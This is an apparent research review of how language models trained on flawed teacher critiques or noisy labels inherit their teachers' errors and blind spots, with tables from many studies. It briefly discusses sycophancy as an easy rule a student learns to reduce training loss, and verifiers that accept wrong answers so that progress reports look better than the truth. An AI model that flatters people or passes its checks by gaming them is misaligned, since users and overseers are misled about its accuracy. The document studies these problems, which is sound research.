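Language models can fall well short of the ideal. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones while a share of the labels, chosen at random, was wrong. Since fewer than half were wrong, a perfect learner would have lost nothing. The results were:

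| Model | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 40% wrong labels, Qwen2 was about as inaccurate as the labels. Llama-2 did better with 30% wrong labels than with none, so small differences mean little, but all three models lost a lot of accuracy at 40%.

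One likely cause of copied errors is memorisation. Earlier research found that neural networks learn the general pattern first and memorise individual wrong labels later, which is why developers often stop training early. Stopping early protects against random errors but doesn't help much with systematic ones, which are themselves general patterns and may be just as quick to learn.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that small models learning to add long numbers still performed well when up to 80% of their training data had random answers. But models trained on their own mistaken answers did worse than models trained on about equally accurate data whose errors were random.

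Errors by real language models also seem to pass to students quite easily. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large language models mark the names of people, places, chemicals and so on in a text, then trained smaller models on the result. The scores below combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

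| Dataset | Large model | Student trained on its labels | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| Wikigold | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| BC5CDR | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |

The students could have scored much higher, as the last column shows, but they stayed within about three points of the large model. If its errors had been mostly random, the students should have scored well above it. The most natural explanation is that they make the same mistakes as the large model, though similar scores don't prove this. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried ignoring labels as unreliable when the student disagreed with them, but this gained only 0.8 to 2.0 points on average.

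### When the student knows more than the teacher

The theory so far assumes that the student starts with no prior knowledge. A real student has already been trained on a large amount of text, which may allow it to recognise that a critique is false. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies this situation, in which a strong student learns from a weaker teacher and outperforms it.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment:

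1. A small model learns a task from correct labels, then labels new examples. It is the supervisor.
2. A large model learns from the supervisor's labels. It is the student.
3. Another copy of the large model learns from correct labels, which shows how well the student could have done.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closes:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

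where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy with correct labels. In an image-recognition example, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student closed 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42%.

When GPT-4 learned language tasks from labels written by a GPT-2-level model, it typically closed about half of the gap between that model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. Students usually closed only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to criticism. Most of these tasks had only two possible labels, so the results apply much more to verdicts than to explanations.

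Burns and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data, the student should imitate its supervisor perfectly and close none of the gap. The gains depend on training stopping before that point. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have closed another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, which suggests that prior knowledge helps a student avoid copying them.

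Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error while keeping its frequency the same. In one test on science questions, a student that could reproduce the supervisor's reasoning exactly barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. This contrast is very similar to the one between teachers A and B.

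They also made imitation trivially easy by adding the supervisor's opinion to each question, and the share of the gap closed fell from about 20% to 0.2%. A critique corpus could contain similar cues. If a teacher tends to approve long answers, for example, the student can predict many of its false approvals from length alone. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a simple rule that explains many of a supervisor's judgements, so a student can reduce its loss a lot by learning it.

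Later theory supports the idea that students gain by averaging and by drawing on their own knowledge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a student is more likely to overtake its teacher when it learns something close to the teacher's average prediction. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) showed that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from the teacher and supply the hard parts from its earlier training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes large gains in some simple networks, where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, but the gains shrink or disappear for other targets and stopping times.

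Prior knowledge also seems to matter in reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answers to some questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and rewarded the model for matching it. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong, but on graph problems they deteriorated at 50%. Llama models learned the wrong answers to mathematics problems almost as fast as the right ones. Averaging alone could not correct a 70% error rate when the wrong answers are consistent, so the Qwen models had probably learned much of the mathematics and science beforehand.

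A strong student can still fail to outperform its teacher, even with unlimited labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied tasks with a misleading cue, such as telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Their theory predicts that, given enough labels, the student always outperforms the teacher if exceptions to the cue are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the examples it labels for the student. When the proportions differed, the gain shrank and could vanish. The same problem could arise if a teacher learns to criticise one mixture of answers and then criticises a different one.

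### When the student can't tell where the teacher errs

Whether an error is random or systematic also depends on the student. Suppose B's student is too weak to notice whether a coefficient is negative, so all the slips look alike to it. B flags 70% of them, and the student learns a probability of 0.7 for every slip. If it chooses the most probable output, it flags them all, and B's blind spot averages out as random errors would. But if negative coefficients made up 60% of the slips, B would flag only 40%, and the same student would flag none, not even the slips that B catches.

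*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) answers this question for students that learn linearly, meaning that training on a mixture of two teachers' labels gives the same mixture of the two resulting students. In the simplest case, the student fully copies the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its squared error is therefore the copied part plus the error it would make with perfect labels. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

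They also proved that unlabelled data can't always show which case applies. In another example, two possible worlds match in every observable fact about the teachers and their students, but training on the first teacher's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. Distinguishing the two worlds requires correct labels. The number of labels needed to choose between teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how their students differ, not on the size of the student. Fine-tuning a whole language model isn't linear, so these formulas don't carry over directly. But the same problem is likely to remain, because a teacher's critiques alone don't reveal which of its regular judgements are wrong.

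## What happens to students trained on flawed critiques?

Students trained on flawed critiques often get better at solving problems, sometimes by a wide margin. In theory, a student with enough data should also repeat its teacher's systematic mistakes. Both can be true, because most experiments score the student's answers and not its critiques. The results don't show how much harm the flaws do, or why the training works despite them.

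### Training on 50,000 unchecked critiques

Wang and colleagues trained three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, to imitate critiques written by GPT-4o. By their own hand count, roughly a fifth of the critiques were inaccurate. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 50,000 answers from each of three sources: the raw web answers, web answers that GPT-4o had approved, and answers that GPT-4o wrote. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on six mathematics tests, which range from school word problems to competition problems.

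| Student | Untrained | Raw answers | Approved answers | GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

All three students did best when trained on critiques of the raw answers, over half of which were wrong. Imitating the answers themselves made all three worse. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o criticise answers from two cleaner mathematics collections, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored only about 53. Errors in the answers therefore seem to do little harm when students train on critiques, presumably because the students aren't learning to imitate the answers. That explanation doesn't cover errors in the critiques, which the students do train to reproduce.

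The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on a set of 500 MATH problems, which is also one of the six tests. The comparison is still fair because they did this for every method, but the scores may be somewhat inflated. Another test, AIME24, has only 30 problems. About two fifths of the lead over imitating GPT-4o's answers comes from a single test, Minerva-Math, where the critique-trained student scored 42.3 and the imitator 25.7.

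A more important limit is that Wang and colleagues didn't train a student on the same critiques with the false ones corrected. The table therefore shows that a corpus with many flaws can be useful, but not how much the flaws reduced the student's performance.

The nearest they came to testing this was to change the teacher. Critiques from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 52.0. That is five points less than with GPT-4o's critiques, though still slightly more than the 50.4 from imitating GPT-4o's own answers. (The second difference comes from Minerva-Math and two extra problems on AIME24, so it is safer to call those two results equal.)

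Nobody counted GPT-4o-mini's errors, so we can't tell whether they caused the five-point gap. Its critiques may also have been less detailed or less clear. A later result is some evidence against blaming the teacher's accuracy. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques by S1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. S1.1-32B solves 85% of the problems on AMC23, a test of 40 competition problems, while GPT-4o solves 47.5%. But the student trained on S1.1-32B's critiques averaged 42.2 on five tests, while the student trained on GPT-4o's critiques averaged 48.9. (Kapusuzoglu and colleagues print 46.9 for the S1.1-32B student, but the five scores they list average 42.2.) The two students came from different research groups, so other details of the training may explain this difference. Still, a teacher's skill at solving problems is a poor guide to how much its critiques will help.

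The gains also depend heavily on the student. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 critiques by a larger Llama model, its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 41.3 to 41.5. Training it instead on the GPT-4o critiques that Wang and colleagues had collected brought the average to 43.5. Training it to imitate the larger Llama model's answers brought the average to 43.7, so critiques had no advantage over plain solutions for this student.

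The results also depend on training settings. With the same corpus but a learning rate five times higher, which means larger adjustments at each step, the critique-trained Llama student fell from 39.3 to 30.1 on a slightly different set of tests, where the untrained model averages 39.0. Anyone who ran only this version would have concluded that critiques do serious damage.

### Why can flawed critiques help?

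There are several possible explanations, and they have quite different implications for how much the truth of a critique matters.

*Critiques contain worked solutions.* The Sound critique in the algebra example, for instance, gives the correct expansion and ends with x = 6. A student could learn from that part much as it would from an ordinary solution, even if the rest of the critique is poor.

This probably contributes, but it can't explain why the Qwen students learned more from GPT-4o's critiques than from its solutions. Length doesn't explain it either, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the training with critiques about as long as the solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2.

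A follow-up makes the contrast between critiques and solutions much sharper. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, built a whole corpus around a single mathematics problem:

1. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions to the problem.
2. Seven stronger models criticised each of the 100 solutions, which gave 700 critiques.
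3. The researchers removed 43 critiques as incorrect or inconsistent, then cut the rest to 600.
4. The student trained to write these critiques.

Another copy of the student trained on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven models. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Student | Untrained | 600 solutions | 600 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 32.8 |
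| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 36.0 |

Every student got worse after training on the solutions and better after training on the critiques. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher after training on 600 critiques of one problem than after training on solutions to 40,900 different problems, where it scored 28.9. A student can't learn much mathematics from a single problem, so the critiques must have changed something more general about how it works.

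The act of checking may itself teach the student, because one that learns to compare each step with what should have happened may do the same in its own work. The one-problem result fits this idea, but it has another possible cause. A student trained on 600 solutions reads the same question 600 times, while the critique-trained student reads 100 different attempts at it. That variety may keep it from memorizing one text, whether or not it learns to check.

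The experiment also provides little evidence about false critiques, because the researchers filtered the critiques first, removing between 2% and 10% for each of the four problems they tried. That is much lower than the 20% in the earlier hand count, perhaps because the teachers were stronger or the filter missed some flaws.

*The errors may be diluted.* If a fifth of 50,000 critiques are inaccurate, the student still trains on 40,000 accurate ones. An inaccurate critique may also be mostly true, like GPT-4o's overly harsh comments on the answer about spheres. And if the errors are scattered, the student can learn the correct judgement because it is more common. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require corpora that differ only in their share of inaccurate critiques, and Wang and colleagues did not make any.

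Imitating raw answers harmed students, which shows that some kinds of bad targets do hurt them. But this is weak evidence about errors, because imitating the answers that GPT-4o had approved barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, so the style of the web answers probably hurt too.

*The student may already know the mathematics.* Training could then be drawing out skills it already has, such as working step by step, and the content of the training text might matter little. In the one-problem study, Wang and colleagues cite research in which random or incorrect rewards also produced large gains for Qwen2.5-Math models, but not for models from two other open families, Llama and OLMo. In their own results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B likewise gained more from the critiques (14.9 points) than the Llama student did (4.2). Part of the larger gain may come from how they tested the untrained Qwen model, since other researchers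 evaluated it more thoroughly and measured a score of 32.2 instead of 27.3.

This last explanation poses the biggest problem for judging a corpus by its results. If almost any text about checking mathematics would have drawn out the same skills, a higher test score isn't evidence that the critiques were correct. The Llama results are more informative on this point, and the gains in them are small.

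### When the critique is only context

The students described so far were trained to write critiques. In Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' method, the student reads the critique during training but learns to write only the teacher's revised answer, so researchers can change the critique without changing the training target.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues made three versions of a corpus of about 10,000 problems. All three had the same questions, the same first answers by the student and the same revised answers as targets, but the critiques differed. The first version paired each first answer with its original critique. The second paired it with a real critique of an answer to an unrelated problem. The third used the same sentence for every critique, saying that the answer was incorrect and asking for a corrected solution. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times on each version and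 averaged the scores.

| Critique in the context | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for this answer | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Fixed sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Written for another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

The student learns from what the critiques say, even though it gets no critique after training. Training on critiques of the wrong problem gave worse results than training on empty boilerplate, and on AMC23 it left the student below the untrained model's score of 22.5. On a fourth test, of easy word problems, all three versions scored the same.

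The differences are smaller than they look. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so training on relevant critiques led to two more correct answers than training on the fixed sentence, and training on unrelated critiques led to a little over three fewer. On the much larger MATH-500, the best and worst versions were only 2.2 points apart. But the versions rank in the same order on all three tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

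The unrelated critiques are a poor model of ordinary teacher errors. If the question is about an equation and the critique is about the charge of an ion, anyone can see that the two don't belong together. The Misplaced critique from the algebra example refers to the right equation and numbers and gives a believable reason, so a student might find such a critique harder to disregard. But it may still contain useful information, such as the true verdict that the answer is wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether a subtly false critique would do more or less harm than an unrelated one.

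It also kept the targets fixed, so false claims could not reach the student through the revised answer, as they normally can on this route. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues give an example of an error passing from the critique to the revised answer. The problem is to find the mass of nitride ions containing 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons. The student divided by 7 electrons per ion, and the critique correctly gave the number as 10.

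But the student had also made a multiplication error that left the mass ten times too large, and the critique didn't mention it. The critique's own calculation ended with 5.605 grams, though its figures give 5.601, and the revised answer repeats 5.605. This slip is trivial, and the missed error did no harm because the teacher recalculated the mass from the start. A more serious slip could have entered the target in the same way.

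Another experiment in the same work varied the share of the student's first answers that were correct. The average score was 39.9 when half were correct, 38.6 when all were correct and 36.8 when none were. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues describe this as a test of "critique correctness" and conclude that the even mixture teaches the student to judge whether a critique is valid. But the critiques could have been equally accurate in every mixture, so the result helps in choosing which answers to criticise and doesn't measure how many false critiques a student can tolerate.

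Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also gave their trained student nonsensical critiques at test time, such as one that mentioned the quadratic formula in a problem about prime numbers. The student ignored the remark and solved the problem, while the untrained model was misled. A few case studies with absurd critiques don't show that the student would resist a believable one. The researchers list misleading and systematically biased critiques as an open question.

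An older experiment did vary the share of bad feedback. *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) trained small models to turn word problems into equations. After each attempt, a critic returned a short comment from a fixed set, such as that an operator in the equation was wrong, and the student learned to produce the correct equation. The feedback was perfect at first, and then random comments replaced a growing share of it in small steps.

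When less than half of the feedback was random, the student did about as well as with perfect feedback. When more than 75% was random, it did equally well at test time whether the critic was perfect or not, so Paul and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore the critic. This protected the student from bad comments, but it also meant losing the large benefit of good ones. A student trained on perfect feedback got 66.0% of the equations right with perfect feedback at test time, and 47.2% with an ordinary trained critic.

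Bad feedback did much more damage after training than during it. A student trained on perfect feedback had learned to rely on it, and when only 25% of the comments at test time were random, the student did worse than with the ordinary critic.

This result is reassuring only about random errors when the target is correct. The correct equation stayed in place however bad the comments were, so the student could always learn from it. The random comments also had no pattern for the student to pick up. A critic that always overlooked missing operators would have been wrong less often, but the student could have learned to trust it when operators were missing.

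The two experiments seem to disagree about the extreme case. Paul and colleagues found that students ignored mostly random feedback, but Kapusuzoglu and colleagues later found that unrelated critiques did harm. This is possibly because Paul and colleagues went through their training data up to 20 times, while Kapusuzoglu and colleagues normally go through theirs once, which may be too little for a student to learn that the critiques are useless.

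### When the teacher knows less

Researchers can also produce worse critiques by withholding information from the teacher. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues did this in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) with agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and talking to a customer. An agent might, for example, change an airline booking without doing a check the airline requires.

Their method, called CAFT, works as follows:

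1. The student attempts a task.
2. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, labels each of the student's actions right or wrong.
3. For each wrong action, the teacher writes a critique and a corrected action.
4. The student trains to write the critique followed by the corrected action. If the teacher approved the action, the student trains to repeat it.

The teacher normally has information that the student lacks, including a list of correct actions and the criteria for success. Zeng and colleagues removed this information and had the same teacher relabel the same attempts. The table gives the percentage of airline and shop tasks that the students then completed.

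| Student | Untrained | Teacher with inside information | Teacher without it | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 34.2 | 44% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 44.7 | 24% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 79% |

The loss averaged 7.5 points, ranging from 12.4 for the weakest student to 2.6 for the strongest, but all three students were still better than before training. This is the clearest case so far in which worse supervision from the same teacher produced worse students. It is also close to the situation of a developer who has no answer key.

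The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from false critiques. Without inside information, the teacher may label the wrong actions as mistakes and suggest worse corrections, and the student learns from all of this together. Zeng and colleagues didn't count how many labels, critiques or corrections became false. Some critiques may have remained true but become vaguer.

The teacher's two kinds of mistake also carry different weights in training. Zeng and colleagues give approved actions a tenth of the weight they give the text that follows a flagged action. If the teacher misses an error, the student trains on the bad action, but only at the low weight. If the teacher flags a good action, the student learns a false explanation and an unnecessary correction at full weight. Since missed errors seem to be more common in model-written critiques, the low weight may limit the damage,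 although Zeng and colleagues chose it because it gave the best results.

In other versions of the experiment, some students trained only on the critiques and others only on the corrected actions. Critiques alone did better for all four students on both kinds of task, by 5.0 points on average. The lead was 17.7 points in one of these eight cases and averaged 3.1 in the other seven. This is further evidence that students learn something from critiques beyond the right answer. But critiques and corrections can't be separated completely, because a critique such as "the agent should have checked the customer's identity first" also reveals much of the correct action.

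Good corrections can still help students more than poor critiques. Students trained only on corrected actions from the teacher with inside information, and without their own mistakes in the context, completed 35.9%, 49.7% and 52.1% of the tasks. Both Gemma students did better this way than with critiques and corrections from the uninformed teacher, though the Nemotron student did worse. So a developer who can get a few correct actions may do better to use them than to collect more unchecked critiques.

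### A strong critic, the student's own critiques and a placebo

Maniparambil and colleagues measured the quality of their critiques before using them, a step mostly missing from the other experiments. Their method gives the critique only to the teacher that scores the student's answer.

One experiment compared critiques by GPT-5.2, called the oracle, with critiques that the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote about its own answers. It also gave the teacher a placebo, a critique of an answer to another problem, and subtracted the placebo's effect. This separated the effect of a critique's content from any change the teacher would make after reading any critique.

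The table shows how often a critique quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error, and how far it then moved the teacher's probabilities away from the student's mistaken text. This shift is measured relative to the normal variation in sound passages.

| Task | Error located, GPT-5.2 | Error located, own critique | Shift, GPT-5.2 | Shift, own critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 57% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.07 |
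| Mathematics | 62% | 18% | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Harder mathematics | 67% | 21% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Even the oracle quoted nothing near a real error in at least a third of the answers. Some of its other quotes were probably false alarms, because critics were instructed to list several possible locations if they weren't sure, though also to report only errors that were certain. On average, its critiques still had a strong effect in the right direction. The student's own critiques located errors about a third as often, and their corrective effect was about a ninth to a sixth as large.

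Qwen3-1.7B wrote one of these critiques about its own solution to a puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth. It listed five errors and described every one as correct, then copied the right answer from the reference solution. A critique like this is useless as an explanation, but it could still help a teacher that reads it, because it ends with the right answer.

The earlier finding that the push away from a mistake depends mostly on the critique's reason helps explain the gap. With the larger Qwen3-8B as the teacher, quoting an error without giving a reason could even make the mistaken text more probable. When a critique did explain the error, some of the probability went to words such as "Wait" and "But", which these models often use to begin correcting themselves. On the logic puzzles, such a word became the teacher's most probable word at 24% of the positions examined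 after an error, compared with 8% after sound sentences.

A signal that looked weak in this analysis could still be useful in training. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. When trained with a method that already used the reference solution, it solved 56.7%. Adding critiques by GPT-5 mini, the oracle in this experiment, raised this to 60.6%, and adding the student's own critiques instead raised it to 59.3%. The self-written critiques achieved about two thirds of the gain, although they misquoted the student's answer more than four times as often as GPT-5 mini's did.

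The conditions in this experiment were unusually favourable, so the result is weak evidence that poor critiques are nearly as good as strong ones. Both critics saw a full solution. The student's answers had already failed an automatic check, so a critic could never approve a wrong answer or flag a correct one. Training used only the part of the teacher's signal that pushed against the student's text, and only in the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it. A misplaced quote would still penalise a sound sentence, but its effect couldn't spread through the whole answer. The placebo critiques appeared only in the analysis, not in training, so the experiment doesn't show how a student would fare if none of the critiques fitted its answers.

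### Nobody has scored what these students say about errors

The studies above score students almost entirely on whether they solve problems, write correct equations or complete tasks. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues had a model rate 20,000 of their teacher's critiques. It rated how informative and specific they were, which false critiques can also be, but not whether they were true.

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing how well these students critique. They asked a student trained on GPT-4o's critiques to check its own solutions and try again if it found a mistake. This lowered its MATH score by 0.6 to 1.7 points compared with answering directly at the same temperature. The student missed errors and also rejected correct solutions.

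In one published example, the student approved a wrong solution and rejected a correct one to the same problem. The problem asks how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible with four bowls in different colours and four glasses in the same colours, and it gives a blue bowl with a yellow glass as an example. The student approved a solution that allowed only matching colours and counted one pairing. It rejected the correct solution, 16, for assuming that the colours had to match, which that solution had not done.

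So a student can become much better at mathematics and still be an unreliable critic. It isn't clear that GPT-4o's flawed critiques caused the unreliability. Wang and colleagues didn't report how often the student's critiques were wrong, or compare them with GPT-4o's critiques of the same answers. The student may have found criticism difficult, as it might have before training.

Average test scores are also a poor way to find a learned blind spot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has learned to accept a certain sign error, which matters in one of every fifty test problems. Even if the student fails all of those problems, its score drops by at most two points. That is about the difference between the longer and shorter critiques in the work of Wang and colleagues, and it is too small to suggest a serious defect.

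None of the experiments described here varies the share of believable false critiques and then scores both the student's answers and its critiques. Such an experiment wouldn't be especially difficult:

1. Take several thousand correct solutions and plant one known error in some of them, such as a sign slip, a wrong unit or a misread condition. Leave the others correct.
2. Have several models criticise all of them, and sort the critiques into true and false by comparing them with the planted errors. This supplies false critiques that a real teacher would write. People should check the explanations in a sample, because a correct verdict and location don't guarantee a correct reason.
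3. Build corpora in which 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the critiques are false, with the same questions and answers and with critiques of similar length. In one series, scatter the false critiques over all kinds of error. In another, concentrate the same number on one kind.
4. Train students from at least two model families on each corpus, several times each, so that a peculiarity of Qwen models or a lucky run can't decide the result.
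5. Test the students on new problems, and have them criticise new answers with planted errors. Count missed errors, false flags and wrong reasons separately for each kind of error.

Larger test sets measure a student's performance more precisely. If a student misses about 10% of a certain kind of error, 1,000 test answers will measure that rate to within about two percentage points. A score of around 50% on the 40 problems of AMC23 is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction.

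If theory is a good guide, scattered false critiques should do little harm at first, while false critiques concentrated on one kind of error should produce a student that misses that kind and otherwise looks normal. A student trained to write false critiques might also become a worse critic while its answers stay good. A student that only reads them could show no damage unless the critiques also changed the revised answers.

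Researchers could start with a test that requires no new training. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B student from Wang and colleagues and the model it started from are both publicly available. Researchers could give these two models and GPT-4o the same answers with planted errors. If the student tends to miss the errors that GPT-4o misses, and the original model misses them less often, the student has probably learned those failures from GPT-4o, its teacher.

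## Does a student inherit what its teacher cannot see?

A blind spot is a kind of error that a teacher regularly fails to notice. It is harder to find in a corpus than other mistakes because the critique usually contains no false explanation. The critique may consist of the word "Correct", or it may truthfully describe a different fault but not this one, like the critique of the koldskål recipe.

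When a teacher misses a kind of error and approves answers that contain it, what the student learns depends on its training. A student trained to write critiques learns to approve such answers too. A student trained to repeat approved answers, like the agents of Zeng and colleagues, practises making the error itself. A student trained only on corrections of rejected answers never gets a correction for this kind of error.

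*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how many errors go uncorrected in this last case. A verifier model accepted or rejected a student's solutions without seeing the answer key, and the researchers then used the key to count the wrong solutions it had accepted. On school word problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the smallest student's wrong solutions but 55% of those by a student with 14 billion parameters, probably because stronger students make subtler errors. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger verifier reduced the share of wrong solutions accepted from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1, one of the stronger verifiers, rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, so it also rejected some correct ones.

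Progress reports that rely on the same verifier miss the same errors. When Rajput and colleagues trained a student on corrections of its rejected answers, the error rate estimated by the verifier stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Their theory predicts that even a successful training loop would leave an error rate at or somewhat below the share of answers that were wrong but accepted at the start. For GPT-4o-mini on the harder problems, that share is 0.39 × 0.42, or about 16%. They couldn't test this because the corrections made their students worse.

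### Why a teacher misses an error

The teacher may lack the knowledge needed to spot an error. For example, a model without knowledge of when Glenn Miller recorded "In the Mood" has no basis for rejecting it as an example of 1920s music.

A critic may also have the knowledge to spot a mistake but make the same one when it solves the problem itself. This seems to have happened to the critics that Elasky and colleagues studied, which misread a puzzle in the same way as the answer they were judging.

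Finally, the teacher may be able to recognise the flaw but not state it. To test for this, researchers can ask the teacher for the relevant fact, have it solve the problem several times, and then ask it directly about the faulty step. If it gets all of this right, it had what it needed to write a correct critique.

A reference answer can keep a teacher from approving a wrong answer, but the teacher's critique may still miss the actual mistake. A teacher given the correct answer x = 6 is unlikely to approve x = 14/3, even if it would have made the same mistake, but it still has to find the faulty step. Maniparambil and colleagues gave their critics a full solution, and Qwen3-8B still quoted a passage near a real error in only 22% to 27% of wrong answers.

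### Solving, judging and explaining

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried to measure how much a model can recognise but doesn't state. They trained the same models to answer questions, to judge whether an answer has a flaw, and to write a critique of it. They then compared these abilities as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
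2. One selection uses the model's own yes-or-no judgement, and keeps the answer it considers less likely to be flawed.
3. Another selection uses the model's critiques, and keeps the answer whose critique describes the less serious valid flaw, according to people or an automatic check.
4. The researchers compare the quality of the selected answers with that of an answer picked at random.

If a model selects better answers by judging them than by critiquing them, it has some information about their quality that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues found that judging worked better on summaries and on a logic task in which a critique has to name a condition that the answer violates, while critiquing worked better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models, so scale alone didn't seem to close it.

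Some of the gap may come from cues about who wrote a summary rather than from hidden knowledge of its specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and rate the summary lower because that person's summaries tend to be worse. It would then rate the summary correctly without detecting any flaw it could describe.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked for unstated knowledge more directly, by inserting the same error in two different places. In one version, the user claims that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui's measure of the blind spot is

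1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error it has to correct is its own rather than the user's. A fall from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. Fourteen open models averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct their own errors but didn't start to without a prompt. Tsui attributes this failure to training data, because half or more of the examples in ordinary fine-tuning collections contain no word like "Wait" or "However". Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors being corrected reduced the blind spot by 76%.

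The models had much more trouble catching errors they had made on their own. When Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could detect the errors they caught this way but had not reported them before. The remaining errors could have any of the three causes, so failing to report detectable errors may explain only a small part of real blind spots.

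Writing a critique can also help a model find errors it would otherwise miss. Maniparambil and colleagues gave models a correct solution and measured how their token probabilities changed as they read a wrong answer. The changes were hardly larger at the errors than elsewhere. Averaged over whole answers, they didn't reliably separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem either. But when the models first used the solution to write a critique, the probabilities changed more at the errors. This doesn't contradict the results on summaries, because those models had been trained to give a verdict and these weren't asked for one.

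### A teacher that repeats an error it can identify

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contains the clearest case of a teacher that can find an error but fails to act on it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student wrote. This works well only if the teacher could reach the right answer from the student's half-finished solution.

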